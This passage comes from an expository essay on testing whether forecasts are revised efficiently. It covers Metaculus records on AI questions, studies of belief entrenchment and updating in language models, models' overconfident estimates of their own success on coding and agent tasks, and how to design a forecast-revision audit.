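The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages the Brier scores of all yes-or-no questions of the form "Will the result be below this value?", so lower is again better. The Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate, gave more weight to users with better records. Metaculus stopped supporting it in November 2024.

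The community clearly knew something about AI, but 64 questions are too few to show how well it was calibrated. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The questions covered everything from export bans to the popularity of research fields, so a good record on them may not carry over to forecasts of AGI's arrival.

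Whether the errors point in one direction matters more for revisions. In July 2021, an analyst examined 64 resolved AI questions and found weak evidence that the community expected too much progress. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen in time, the median forecasts implied about 17 successes, but only 11 occurred. If the questions were independent, which is unlikely, so few successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time.

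The analyst also checked the date questions that the community had expected to resolve by 2021. The community had given five milestones at least a 75% chance of having arrived by then, but only two had. Of all 41 date questions, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. This doesn't show that milestones generally arrive sooner than forecast, because a question with a distant median could only have resolved by 2021 if its milestone came early.

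In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI forecasting questions from Metaculus, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Seventy per cent of the forecasts scored better than a uniform distribution over the permitted range. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to miss by a lot. More results fell below their 10th percentile than between it and the median.

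According to the analysis, some of these measures are weak evidence about AI. One concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. When Todd scored more recent forecasts from other groups in October 2026, most were underestimates. Correcting those later forecasts for the excess optimism of 2021 would have made them worse.

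None of these records covers forecasts that users make years in advance, such as those for the two AGI dates. In 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved yes-or-no questions, on any subject, for which it could score forecasts made five years before the outcome.

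## How language models' confidence changes as they reason and read

A language model is a single source, so its probabilities can't change because users join or leave, as the combined forecasts on Metaculus can. Researchers can also ask it thousands of questions. But a revision test needs earlier probabilities as well as the final one, and a model usually states a probability only at the end, if at all.

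### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues obtained the earlier probabilities from a second model. The model under test wrote out its reasoning in separate steps. A judge, GPT-4o, then read the question and the steps and gave a probability for each step that the answer was yes. The researchers regressed the change in this probability on its starting value:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

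The Martingale Score is the estimate of $\beta_1$. If beliefs of 50% don't change on average, a score of 0.1 means that a belief of 80% rises by an average of 3 points at the next step and a belief of 20% falls by 3. He et al. use the term "belief entrenchment" for a tendency to move towards the side already favoured.

The questions came from three domains. The forecasting questions were from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second domain was ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the third, the model decided whether a leading AI conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model ran in three settings: without a system prompt, with a prompt to consider that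 it might be wrong, and with a prompt to give only arguments for its existing belief.

That makes 54 setups in which a model reasoned alone, step by step (chain of thought), and 51 of them had positive scores. In another 54, two copies of the model argued opposite sides of a debate. The debate averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Domain | Chain of thought: mean score | Significantly positive | Debate: mean score | Significantly positive |
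|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

The 0.086 for paper review matches the published scores only if one drops three negative scores or ignores their signs. The ordinary average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from the prompt to give only arguments for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. That prompt did produce the most entrenchment in forecasting, with an average score of 0.062, compared with 0.031 without a prompt and 0.018 with the prompt to be self-critical.

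He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results fit this conclusion, but for paper review, debate scores were higher than chain-of-thought scores. The debate estimates are also noisier. On ChangeMyView, GPT-4o's debate score of 0.094 was not statistically significant, even though DeepSeek R1's smaller chain-of-thought score of 0.050 was.

The scores look small because they apply to a single step. One of the other judge models gave about 6.5 probabilities per problem, which suggests five or six steps. If the slope stayed the same at every step, five steps would raise an average belief from 80% to 86% in forecasting and from 80% to 99% on ChangeMyView.

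### What a positive slope means

A positive Martingale Score means that high and low beliefs tend to move further apart, not that one revision predicts the next. If the rest of each revision is unpredictable, a slope of 0.037 produces an autocorrelation of only about 0.04 between successive revisions. The score therefore can't be compared with the slopes in Nordhaus's tests, where 0.037 would mean almost no smoothing.

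The score also doesn't show which error the model is making. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, where the correct starting probability is 20%, confirmation bias and underreaction both push the average belief further below 20%. Either error would produce a positive slope across many questions, but only confirmation bias makes a forecaster too sure.

Outcomes help to tell these explanations apart. He and colleagues compared the absolute value of each setup's Martingale Score with its Brier score and found that larger values went with worse forecasts. On their fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponds to a Brier score above 0.25. A forecaster who leans the right way but not far enough always has an expected Brier score below 0.25, so underreaction alone can't explain the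 results above that level. The relationship between the two scores also held in regressions that controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. He and colleagues did not demonstrate it for paper review, and ChangeMyView has no right answers to check against.

More extreme beliefs can be more accurate, though. On questions with known answers, the models' reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. If a first impression is too cautious, becoming more confident corrects it and also produces a positive slope.

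### How the judge could create the slope

The judge could produce a positive slope even if the model's beliefs were a martingale. People often hedge early in an argument and state their view more firmly later, and models learned to write from people. Suppose the judge reads an 80% belief as 77% at one step because the text sounds tentative, then reads it correctly at the next. If it misreads other beliefs in proportion to their distance from 50%, the slope is 0.11. If it reads 80% as 79% instead, the slope is 0.03. This error would affect every step only if the text kept sounding less tentative as it went on.

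The way the judge saw the steps could have a similar effect. GPT-4o received the whole chain at once, with instructions to base each probability only on the current and earlier steps. If it failed to ignore the ending, its early probabilities would already contain part of the later revision. Let $k$ be the share that leaks in, $V$ the variance of the true revisions and $\operatorname{Var}(b)$ the variance of the true starting beliefs. For a model whose beliefs are a martingale, the measured slope is then

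$$\frac{k(1-k)\,V}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + k^2 V}$$

If starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, a leak of one tenth produces a slope of 0.02. If revisions also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is 0.09. Nobody has measured the leak, but a researcher could measure it by giving the judge the same steps one at a time and comparing the scores.

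There is also some doubt about whose beliefs were measured. The prompt asked the judge, GPT-4o, for its own probability as "an independent third-party observer", and the first entry, which contained no reasoning, recorded the judge's initial opinion of the question. Part of the measured change may therefore reflect how much the argument persuaded the judge.

He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's probabilities with those of other judges. The correlation was 0.78 with DeepSeek V3 across 3,834 problems, and about 0.75 with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For two human evaluators, who rated about 20 problems each, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. He and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that judge bias explains the results. But correlation shows only that the judges rank and space the beliefs similarly. Two judges could agree perfectly and still produce a false slope if both rated tentative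 text too close to 50%, or if both were influenced by the ending.

Random misreading can't explain the positive scores. If the judge reads a belief as higher than it is, the next change will tend to look like a fall, which pushes the slope in the negative direction and would hide entrenchment.

### When a model reads its own answers

A separate line of research avoids judges by testing what happens when a model generates its own data. Suppose a Bayesian who initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely sees six heads in eight tosses. The probability that the next toss is heads is 7/10. The Bayesian now simulates a toss with that probability and treats the result as real. The probability becomes 8/11 after a simulated head and 7/11 after a tail:

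$$0.7 \times \tfrac{8}{11} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{7}{11} = 0.7$$

If a Bayesian makes up a coin toss using their own forecast and then updates on it, the forecast stays the same on average, because a made-up toss provides no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have this property when they continue simple random sequences, such as coin tosses. The models did not, and the researchers concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

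Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. As He and colleagues summarise it, models that saw many coin flips updated as a Bayesian would, despite starting with a biased prior. The two findings are compatible because a model can respond well to tosses it is given and still drift when it continues the sequence itself.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer one question repeatedly, with one letter per line, so it could see all its earlier answers. Before each new answer, they calculated the model's exact probability for every option from its internal scores. If these probabilities formed a martingale, their average across many runs would stay the same from the first line to the last.

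On one question from a commonsense test, the averages for the model Llama-3.1-8B shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. If those answers are all the same, the next will probably match them, but several options remain plausible if they vary. The researchers also note that stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't prove that one exists.

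One remedy was to ask the question several times in the ordinary way and put these "seed" answers at the start of the list, which removed much of the early drift. Another was to fine-tune the model so that its prediction for the next answer matched its average prediction for answers a few lines later. Both reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and a second small model, OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best.

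However, a model's final belief can be worse than its initial one. These are Llama-3.1-8B's results on the common-sense test. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
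| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the repeated answers levelled off but were right far less often than a single answer. Adding seeds restored accuracy but worsened calibration. Fine-tuning with five seeds improved calibration on all three tests, but fine-tuning with one seed worsened it on two of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing martingale violations makes a model self-consistent but doesn't guarantee that its confidence is justified.

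### When new data arrives

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, studied models that received new evidence as they worked, unlike the models in He and colleagues' chain-of-thought tests. Over ten rounds, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 each chose batches of laboratory experiments, seeing the results of one batch before choosing the next. The results came from existing datasets on proteins, chemical reactions and materials. After each round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient was to be part of the best combination.

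All five models overreacted. The Martingale slope was negative and movement exceeded uncertainty reduction at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced chemical names with generic labels and when they disguised the task as a choice between things like cars and birds.

A noisy judge would produce both signs of overreaction, so Akke and colleagues corrected for noise. They replaced the usual slope with

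$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

The reading error in the belief from one round earlier, $b_{t-1}$, doesn't affect the next two readings. In a simulation of a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The movement test was also corrected for the movement that came from noise, which was estimated from successive changes.

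The correction works only if the judge's errors in different rounds are unrelated, so it wouldn't remove the effect of consistently misreading a model's style. As a check, the researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose, and again found overreaction. The two measures aren't fully independent, because the judge could often see the chosen experiments in the text.

Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they have rich background knowledge but no new data, and overreact to a few noisy results. This may be right, but their study also differs from the other in using newer models, correcting for noise and having the judge read one round at a time, so that later steps could not leak into its judgments. To test the explanation, researchers would have to run the same models and the same judge with and without new data.

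Reporting noise is large enough to matter even when a model states its own probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured probabilities before and after adding one sentence that strengthened or weakened a claim. For the models the researchers ran locally, two answers to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, this noise would give a perfect Bayesian a slope between about −0.07 and −0.11. The models' final probabilities were 35 to 57 points higher after strengthening sentences than after weakening ones. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so nobody knows whether the models moved too far.

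### News about real events

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a Metaculus question and a news item. Six small models forecast each question as of the day it was posted, then again as of the day of the news, this time with the headline included. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's prediction, which they used as the standard.

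Changes in the models' stated probabilities matched the direction of the community's forecast (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked three of the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best was right 49% of the time. Adding every earlier news item made the two larger models less accurate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models underreact to news.

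The published numbers don't show whether models revise their forecasts too little or too much. The main measure of revision size is the squared difference between the model's change and the community's, which is large in either case. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express the revision of five percentage points that a minor news story might justify. The community prediction is also an imperfect standard, because it can lag behind the news or move when new users join. Comparing the average size of the two changes, or regressing one on the other, would be a more direct test.

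Other studies in 2026 found that models updated unreliably, though not always with the same bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they learn of an exception to a rule, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that giving a model the same observations in a different order could change its final estimates. A Bayesian would reach the same belief in either order, so at least one of the model's answers must have been wrong.

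Telling a model not to anchor on its earlier judgments may not make it more accurate. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models information about patients in stages. An instruction to avoid anchoring reduced the influence of the previous assessment but increased the average error. A designer who looked only at how the models revised their assessments would have thought the instruction worked.

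Some forecasting systems are designed to improve how models update their probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that searches for information and revises its probability after each search. In one variant, the model only estimates how strong each new piece of evidence is, and a formula combines that estimate with the current probability. The model doesn't see the current probability, so its estimate can't be influenced by it. But if several articles repeat the same story, multiplying their strengths counts the story several times.

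### The same question on successive dates

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi at five points between each market's opening and closing, with and without web search. Each model therefore made four revisions per market, or 600 in each condition, far more than any human forecaster of AI timelines has published.

Lee and colleagues compared the accuracy of these forecasts with that of market prices. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower (better) than the market's just after the market opened, but 83% higher just before it closed. The other nine models also did worse relative to the market at the end than at the start.

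Slow updating could cause this pattern, because it makes late forecasts too cautious, but the models may instead have missed information that traders had. The late gap also looks larger than it is in percentage terms, because market prices are very accurate just before closing. If the market's Brier score was 0.02, for example, the model's was only 0.037.

The models may also avoid extreme probabilities at every stage. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models tended to be more cautious than the market even when they saw its prices, and that Claude Sonnet 4 was especially reluctant to give very high probabilities. This would act like a fixed anchor at 50% and cause the largest errors shortly before the market closes, when the right answer is usually near 0% or 100%.

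The *TimeSeek* forecasts could help separate these explanations. Without search, a model gets no new information between dates except that time has passed, so most of its changes should be noise. Researchers could subtract that noise from the changes the model makes with search to estimate roughly how much it responds to news. But each run starts afresh, so a model can't anchor on its earlier forecast unless researchers show it. Comparing runs with and without the earlier forecast would show whether seeing it makes the model's forecasts smoother.

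*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) takes models' earlier forecasts into account. Models forecast the next two values of a simulated series, saw the first and forecast again, so they forecast many of the values twice. Smaller models made errors similar to people's in such experiments.

### How current systems compare with skilled humans

Many of these results come from models that forecast poorly. The models in He and colleagues' study had Brier scores near 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. Current forecasting systems are much more accurate.

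In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 automated forecasters ("bots") competed on questions that resolved between January and May 2026. As a benchmark, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company Preseen came third in a recent Metaculus Cup, behind two humans.

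The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result from the institute's own benchmark. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current price. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection matters for revision tests because a system that copies the market also copies the market's revisions, and will look efficient whenever the market is.

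Even if a system is nearly as accurate as human forecasters, it may not revise its forecasts efficiently, since human tournament forecasters also moved theirs too much. To find out, researchers would have to run the revision tests on current systems with market prices hidden.

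## How language models revise estimates of their own abilities

No market quotes a price for whether a particular model will fix a particular bug, so a model that estimates its own chances has no market forecast to copy. A self-assessment is a model's stated chance of completing a task, given before, during or after the attempt. A model's self-assessments of one attempt are fixed-event forecasts, and the grade completes the series, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If $p_0$ is the estimate before the attempt, $p_T$ the one after it and $Y$ the grade, then

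$$Y - p_0 = (p_1-p_0) + (p_2-p_1) + \dots + (p_T-p_{T-1}) + (Y-p_T)$$

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the correct estimate at each step as the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given its history so far. Estimates that always matched this probability would form a martingale. Estimates of whether the latest step was correct don't belong in the series because they answer a different question. Grades often arrive within hours, so researchers can measure the last term of the series, which is whether the attempt succeeded. Nobody can yet do this for forecasts of AGI.

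### Estimates before and during coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them try. They switched off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the problem before estimating its chances. They also warned the models in the prompt that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model was overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the less capable ones, but there was no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

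Most models' estimates still predicted better than chance which problems they would solve. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 10 points to every estimate leaves AUROC unchanged, so a model's estimates can rank problems well and still be far too high.

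Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each. The models estimated their chances of success after every call and again after submitting their work. The researchers expected the estimates to improve, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

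When a model finished a task early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to keep easy tasks in the average. Otherwise, the average could fall just because those tasks had dropped out. A regression of each revision on the previous one, however, would have to exclude the carried-forward values, because they add revisions of zero that the model never made.

### Learning from success and failure

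In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. Half of the tasks were problems that every model had solved before, and half were problems that every model had failed. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of the two kinds. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, and a model learned the result of each one it accepted.

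GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed over the nine contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average estimate fell somewhat, and by the fifth contract the model was accepting about half of the offers. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 greatly increased their profits, mainly by declining more contracts; they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above the correct 50%.

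An estimate that stays above 50% after equal numbers of successes and failures isn't enough to show that a model learns slowly. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as ten earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should fall to (8 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 67%. If the initial estimate has the weight of only two tasks, the new one should be 56%. Barely changing the estimate makes sense only if the model had very strong reasons for its initial estimate, which was wrong here.

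The experiment doesn't isolate the speed of learning, because a model that declines contracts sees fewer results. The instructions also stated that an earlier failure on an accepted contract meant the model had been overconfident, so some of the fall in Sonnet 3.5's estimates may come from following instructions.

### Agents in 2026

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 harder coding tasks. One agent did the work, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. These are the average estimates, with those before the attempt calculated from the published overconfidence:

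| Model | Before | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The assessors had different information and instructions, which may explain why the models seem to lose confidence and then recover it. The mid-task assessor saw the work so far and looked for signs of confusion, while the final assessor reviewed only the finished code. Only the three mid-task columns come close to being a series of revisions.

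Between those columns, estimates fell on 71% of tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. The falls did almost nothing to separate successes from failures, whose average estimates stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Subtracting a fixed amount from every early estimate would have improved calibration just as much.

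Estimates also fell on long web-research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-weight models had an average confidence of 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but succeeded only about 31% of the time. Average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway and reached 0.85 at the end. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so early progress was a poor guide to the result, which may explain the low AUROC halfway. But a forecaster with so little information should have stayed near the 31% success rate.

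Li and colleagues also compared final confidence with average confidence over the first 70% of each attempt. Final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was correct and 6 points lower when it was wrong. With 31% of answers correct, these changes average to about zero, which doesn't match the 12-point fall. The two comparisons probably used different baselines or sets of attempts.

A model whose confidence falls late in an attempt can seem better at judging its own progress than it is, because long attempts often fail. In Hathidara's three test environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success or failure with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. A fairer test compares the model's confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

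The newest models have similar problems. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. Before starting, the models predicted that they would meet almost all of each task's requirements. They lowered these estimates as they worked, but the estimates were still too high at the end. Bad luck may explain part of the drop, since the simulator was programmed to make some actions fail.

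Yang and colleagues asked language models to forecast which requirements they would meet and to give the probability that the forecast was exactly right. When a model changes its forecast, this probability refers to a different event, so only pairs of successive reports with the same forecast give true revisions. The models kept the same forecast in 87.5% of pairs. In these pairs, their confidence rose after steps that they believed had made progress, even if nothing had changed, though it rose more after real progress.

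### Holding firm and giving way

Language models can stick with an answer too strongly and also change it too readily when challenged. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it an answer and an accuracy rating from another model, which they had invented. In some runs the prompt included Gemma's first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

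The researchers calculated confidence in the first answer from the model's internal scores, before and after the advice, and compared the final value with that of a Bayesian who started from the same confidence. This table gives the average difference in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning too much confidence:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
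| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma much more confident, although this gave it no new evidence. Disagreement made it far too doubtful when the answer was hidden. When both effects were present, they largely cancelled, leaving what looks like mild overconfidence. The combined effect was not the sum of the two, which would be −9.0.

Suppose Gemma is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds that Gemma is right should fall from 3 to 3 × 3/7, which is a probability of 56%. With its answer hidden, Gemma moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which here would take it to 27%. If seeing its answer then added 21 points, it would end at 48%, eight points from the correct value, and someone who saw only that final number might conclude that the model handles criticism quite well.

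In a longer conversation, the two effects could also occur at different times. The model's confidence might rise gradually as it rereads its own work, then drop too far after a critical comment. A test for drift might then show none, though the movement test might still detect the problem. But if both effects act within a single revision, only an experiment that varies them separately can distinguish them.

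Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched away from a visible answer 33% of the time when told the answer came from another model, compared with 13% when the answer was presented as its own. They attribute the difference to a drive for self-consistency and suggest that training on human feedback may cause the model's oversensitivity to disagreement.

Newer models vary widely in how firmly they stick to an answer. On one type of problem in *DERELAB*, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations where the correct answer had changed, while GPT-5-mini did so in at most 5%.

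### A hypothetical fall from 80% to 60%

Suppose a model attempts many long tasks and completes 40% of them. These are its average estimates:

| Point in the task | Average estimate | Change to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 80% | −10 points |
| Halfway | 70% | −10 points |
| After the attempt | 60% | −20 points |
| Grade | 40% | – |

The initial estimate of 80% is 40 points too high. The two falls of 10 points are predictable revision, because anyone who knew this record could expect them on the next task. The model could therefore have said 60% at the start. The last 20 points are remaining bias, which can be detected only from the grades. Either error can occur without the other. A model that always said 60% would have the same remaining bias but no predictable revisions. If it said 60%, 50% and 40% instead, it would still revise predictably, but its final estimate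 would be correct.

The averages don't show whether the cause is steady drift or smoothing. A model that smoothed towards 40%, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each time, would give estimates of 80%, 70% and 62.5%, which is almost the same series.

If the same three numbers come from a single attempt, they prove neither kind of error. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model looking for a bug. At the start, it has a one in three chance of finding the bug by halfway, which would raise its estimate to 100%. Otherwise the estimate falls to 70%. It then has a one in four chance of finding the bug by the end, and otherwise falls to 60%:

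$$\tfrac13 \times 100\% + \tfrac23 \times 70\% = 80\%, \qquad \tfrac14 \times 100\% + \tfrac34 \times 60\% = 70\%$$

In half of this model's attempts, its estimate would fall from 80% to 70% to 60%, and 60% of those attempts would succeed. An attempt estimated at 60% should fail 40% of the time, so one failure isn't evidence of bias either. It takes nearly 50 independent tasks to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 40% from a stated rate of 60%.

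Researchers can also measure the correct estimate of a model's chance of success on a single task, which is rarely possible with human forecasters. They can save the state of the work halfway and have the model continue from there 20 times. If eight runs succeed, the correct halfway estimate was about 40%, give or take 22 points.

### What a stated probability measures

A model's estimate of its own abilities can change without a change of belief, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, some models' answers to the same prompt differed by about 9 points on average. That implies a standard deviation of about 8 points for each answer and about 11 for the difference between two answers, so a single fall of 10 points could easily be noise. Averaging 16 independent answers for each estimate would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 3 points.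 *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that repeated runs are needed even with the random choice of words turned off, because computing errors and unannounced model updates can still change the answer.

Prompt wording also affects models' estimates, though by varying amounts. In *Look It Up* (2025), answers to two nearly identical requests for a confidence score had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between two answer formats was only 0.13. When Kaddour and colleagues told the final assessor to look for bugs, its average estimates for the same code fell by up to 15 points. Changing the prompt partway through a task could therefore change an estimate more than the work itself does.

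Models' earlier answers can also influence their later ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answered the same mathematics problems repeatedly while it could still see its earlier reasoning and answers. After one repetition, it gave its answer a probability close to 100%, although it had not become more accurate. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), when researchers removed models' earlier replies from conversations about videos, all seven models' final answers depended more on the video.

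*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tried to separate memory from noise by asking models five times in one conversation and five times in fresh ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 points within a conversation and by 0.4 points across fresh ones. The design is more useful than the result, because the study used only 15 questions per model. For one model, calibration error fell from 0.33 to almost zero across the fresh conversations. A model can't learn from conversations it doesn't remember, so the drop suggests a problem with the measurement.

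Training may teach a model to sound confident or consistent whatever the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training raised calibration error by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. The trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it, by 16 to 27 points depending on the measure of confidence.

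None of these studies varied a reward for consistency, so its effect on self-assessments remains conjecture. Rewards can change stated confidence, though. When Hathidara rewarded a small model for estimates that matched the outcomes of its attempts, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. If training instead rewarded a model for repeating its first estimate, the model would pass every test for predictable revisions, as would the weather forecaster who always says 50%, because neither would ever revise an estimate.

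These checks help to separate the explanations:

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Ask many times from the same saved state, in separate fresh contexts | The answers vary about as much as the revisions |
| Wording | Repeat this with several equivalent prompts | Averages differ between prompts |
| Memory of earlier answers | Give a fresh context the same work and evidence, with and without the earlier estimates | Estimates are closer to the earlier ones when the model can see them |
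| Attachment to its own answer | Present the same answer as the user's or another model's | Confidence drops |
| Training | Give identical saved transcripts to versions of the model from before and after training | The versions revise differently |

When researchers ask a model for a new estimate in a fresh context, that context should include the record of its work. Without the record, the model loses its evidence, and a changed estimate may only reflect that loss. Even a good record may have little influence on the estimate. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), the confidence of models that work with images changed little when researchers replaced or removed the reasoning that came before it.

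Models seem to act on their self-assessments, which is one reason to treat those assessments as beliefs. In the contract experiment, nearly all decisions fitted a rule of accepting whenever the stated chance of success was above some threshold. However, each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision match the number it had just written. A stricter test would ask for the estimate and the decision in separate, fresh contexts.

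## How to run an audit and read its result

Before anyone forecasts, the organiser of the audit writes down one target, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2030. The organiser also states who will decide whether it has arrived and on what evidence, and whether the forecast assumes that governments won't slow AI down. This wording stays fixed until the question resolves.

The organiser also sets the dates, for example the first Monday of each quarter. Forecasters who choose their own dates may publish mainly after striking news, and their records then leave out the quiet periods when an approaching deadline should have lowered their probabilities. Everyone answers on every date, even if nothing has changed. A repeated answer counts as a revision of zero, and without it the organiser couldn't tell whether the forecast had changed.

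Each answer should be a full distribution, with the chance of arrival by several fixed dates and the chance that the milestone never arrives. Auditors can then test probabilities instead of medians, which can drift even when the forecaster makes no error. They can also test forecasters' stated uncertainty. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) did this for growth, inflation and unemployment in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*. Uncertainty about a year's growth should fall as the year goes on, and they found strong evidence that it did. The economist Sebastiano Manzan had reached the opposite conclusion using a regression designed for point forecasts. Revisions to a point forecast should average zero, but revisions to a variance should be negative on average because we expect the variance to fall.

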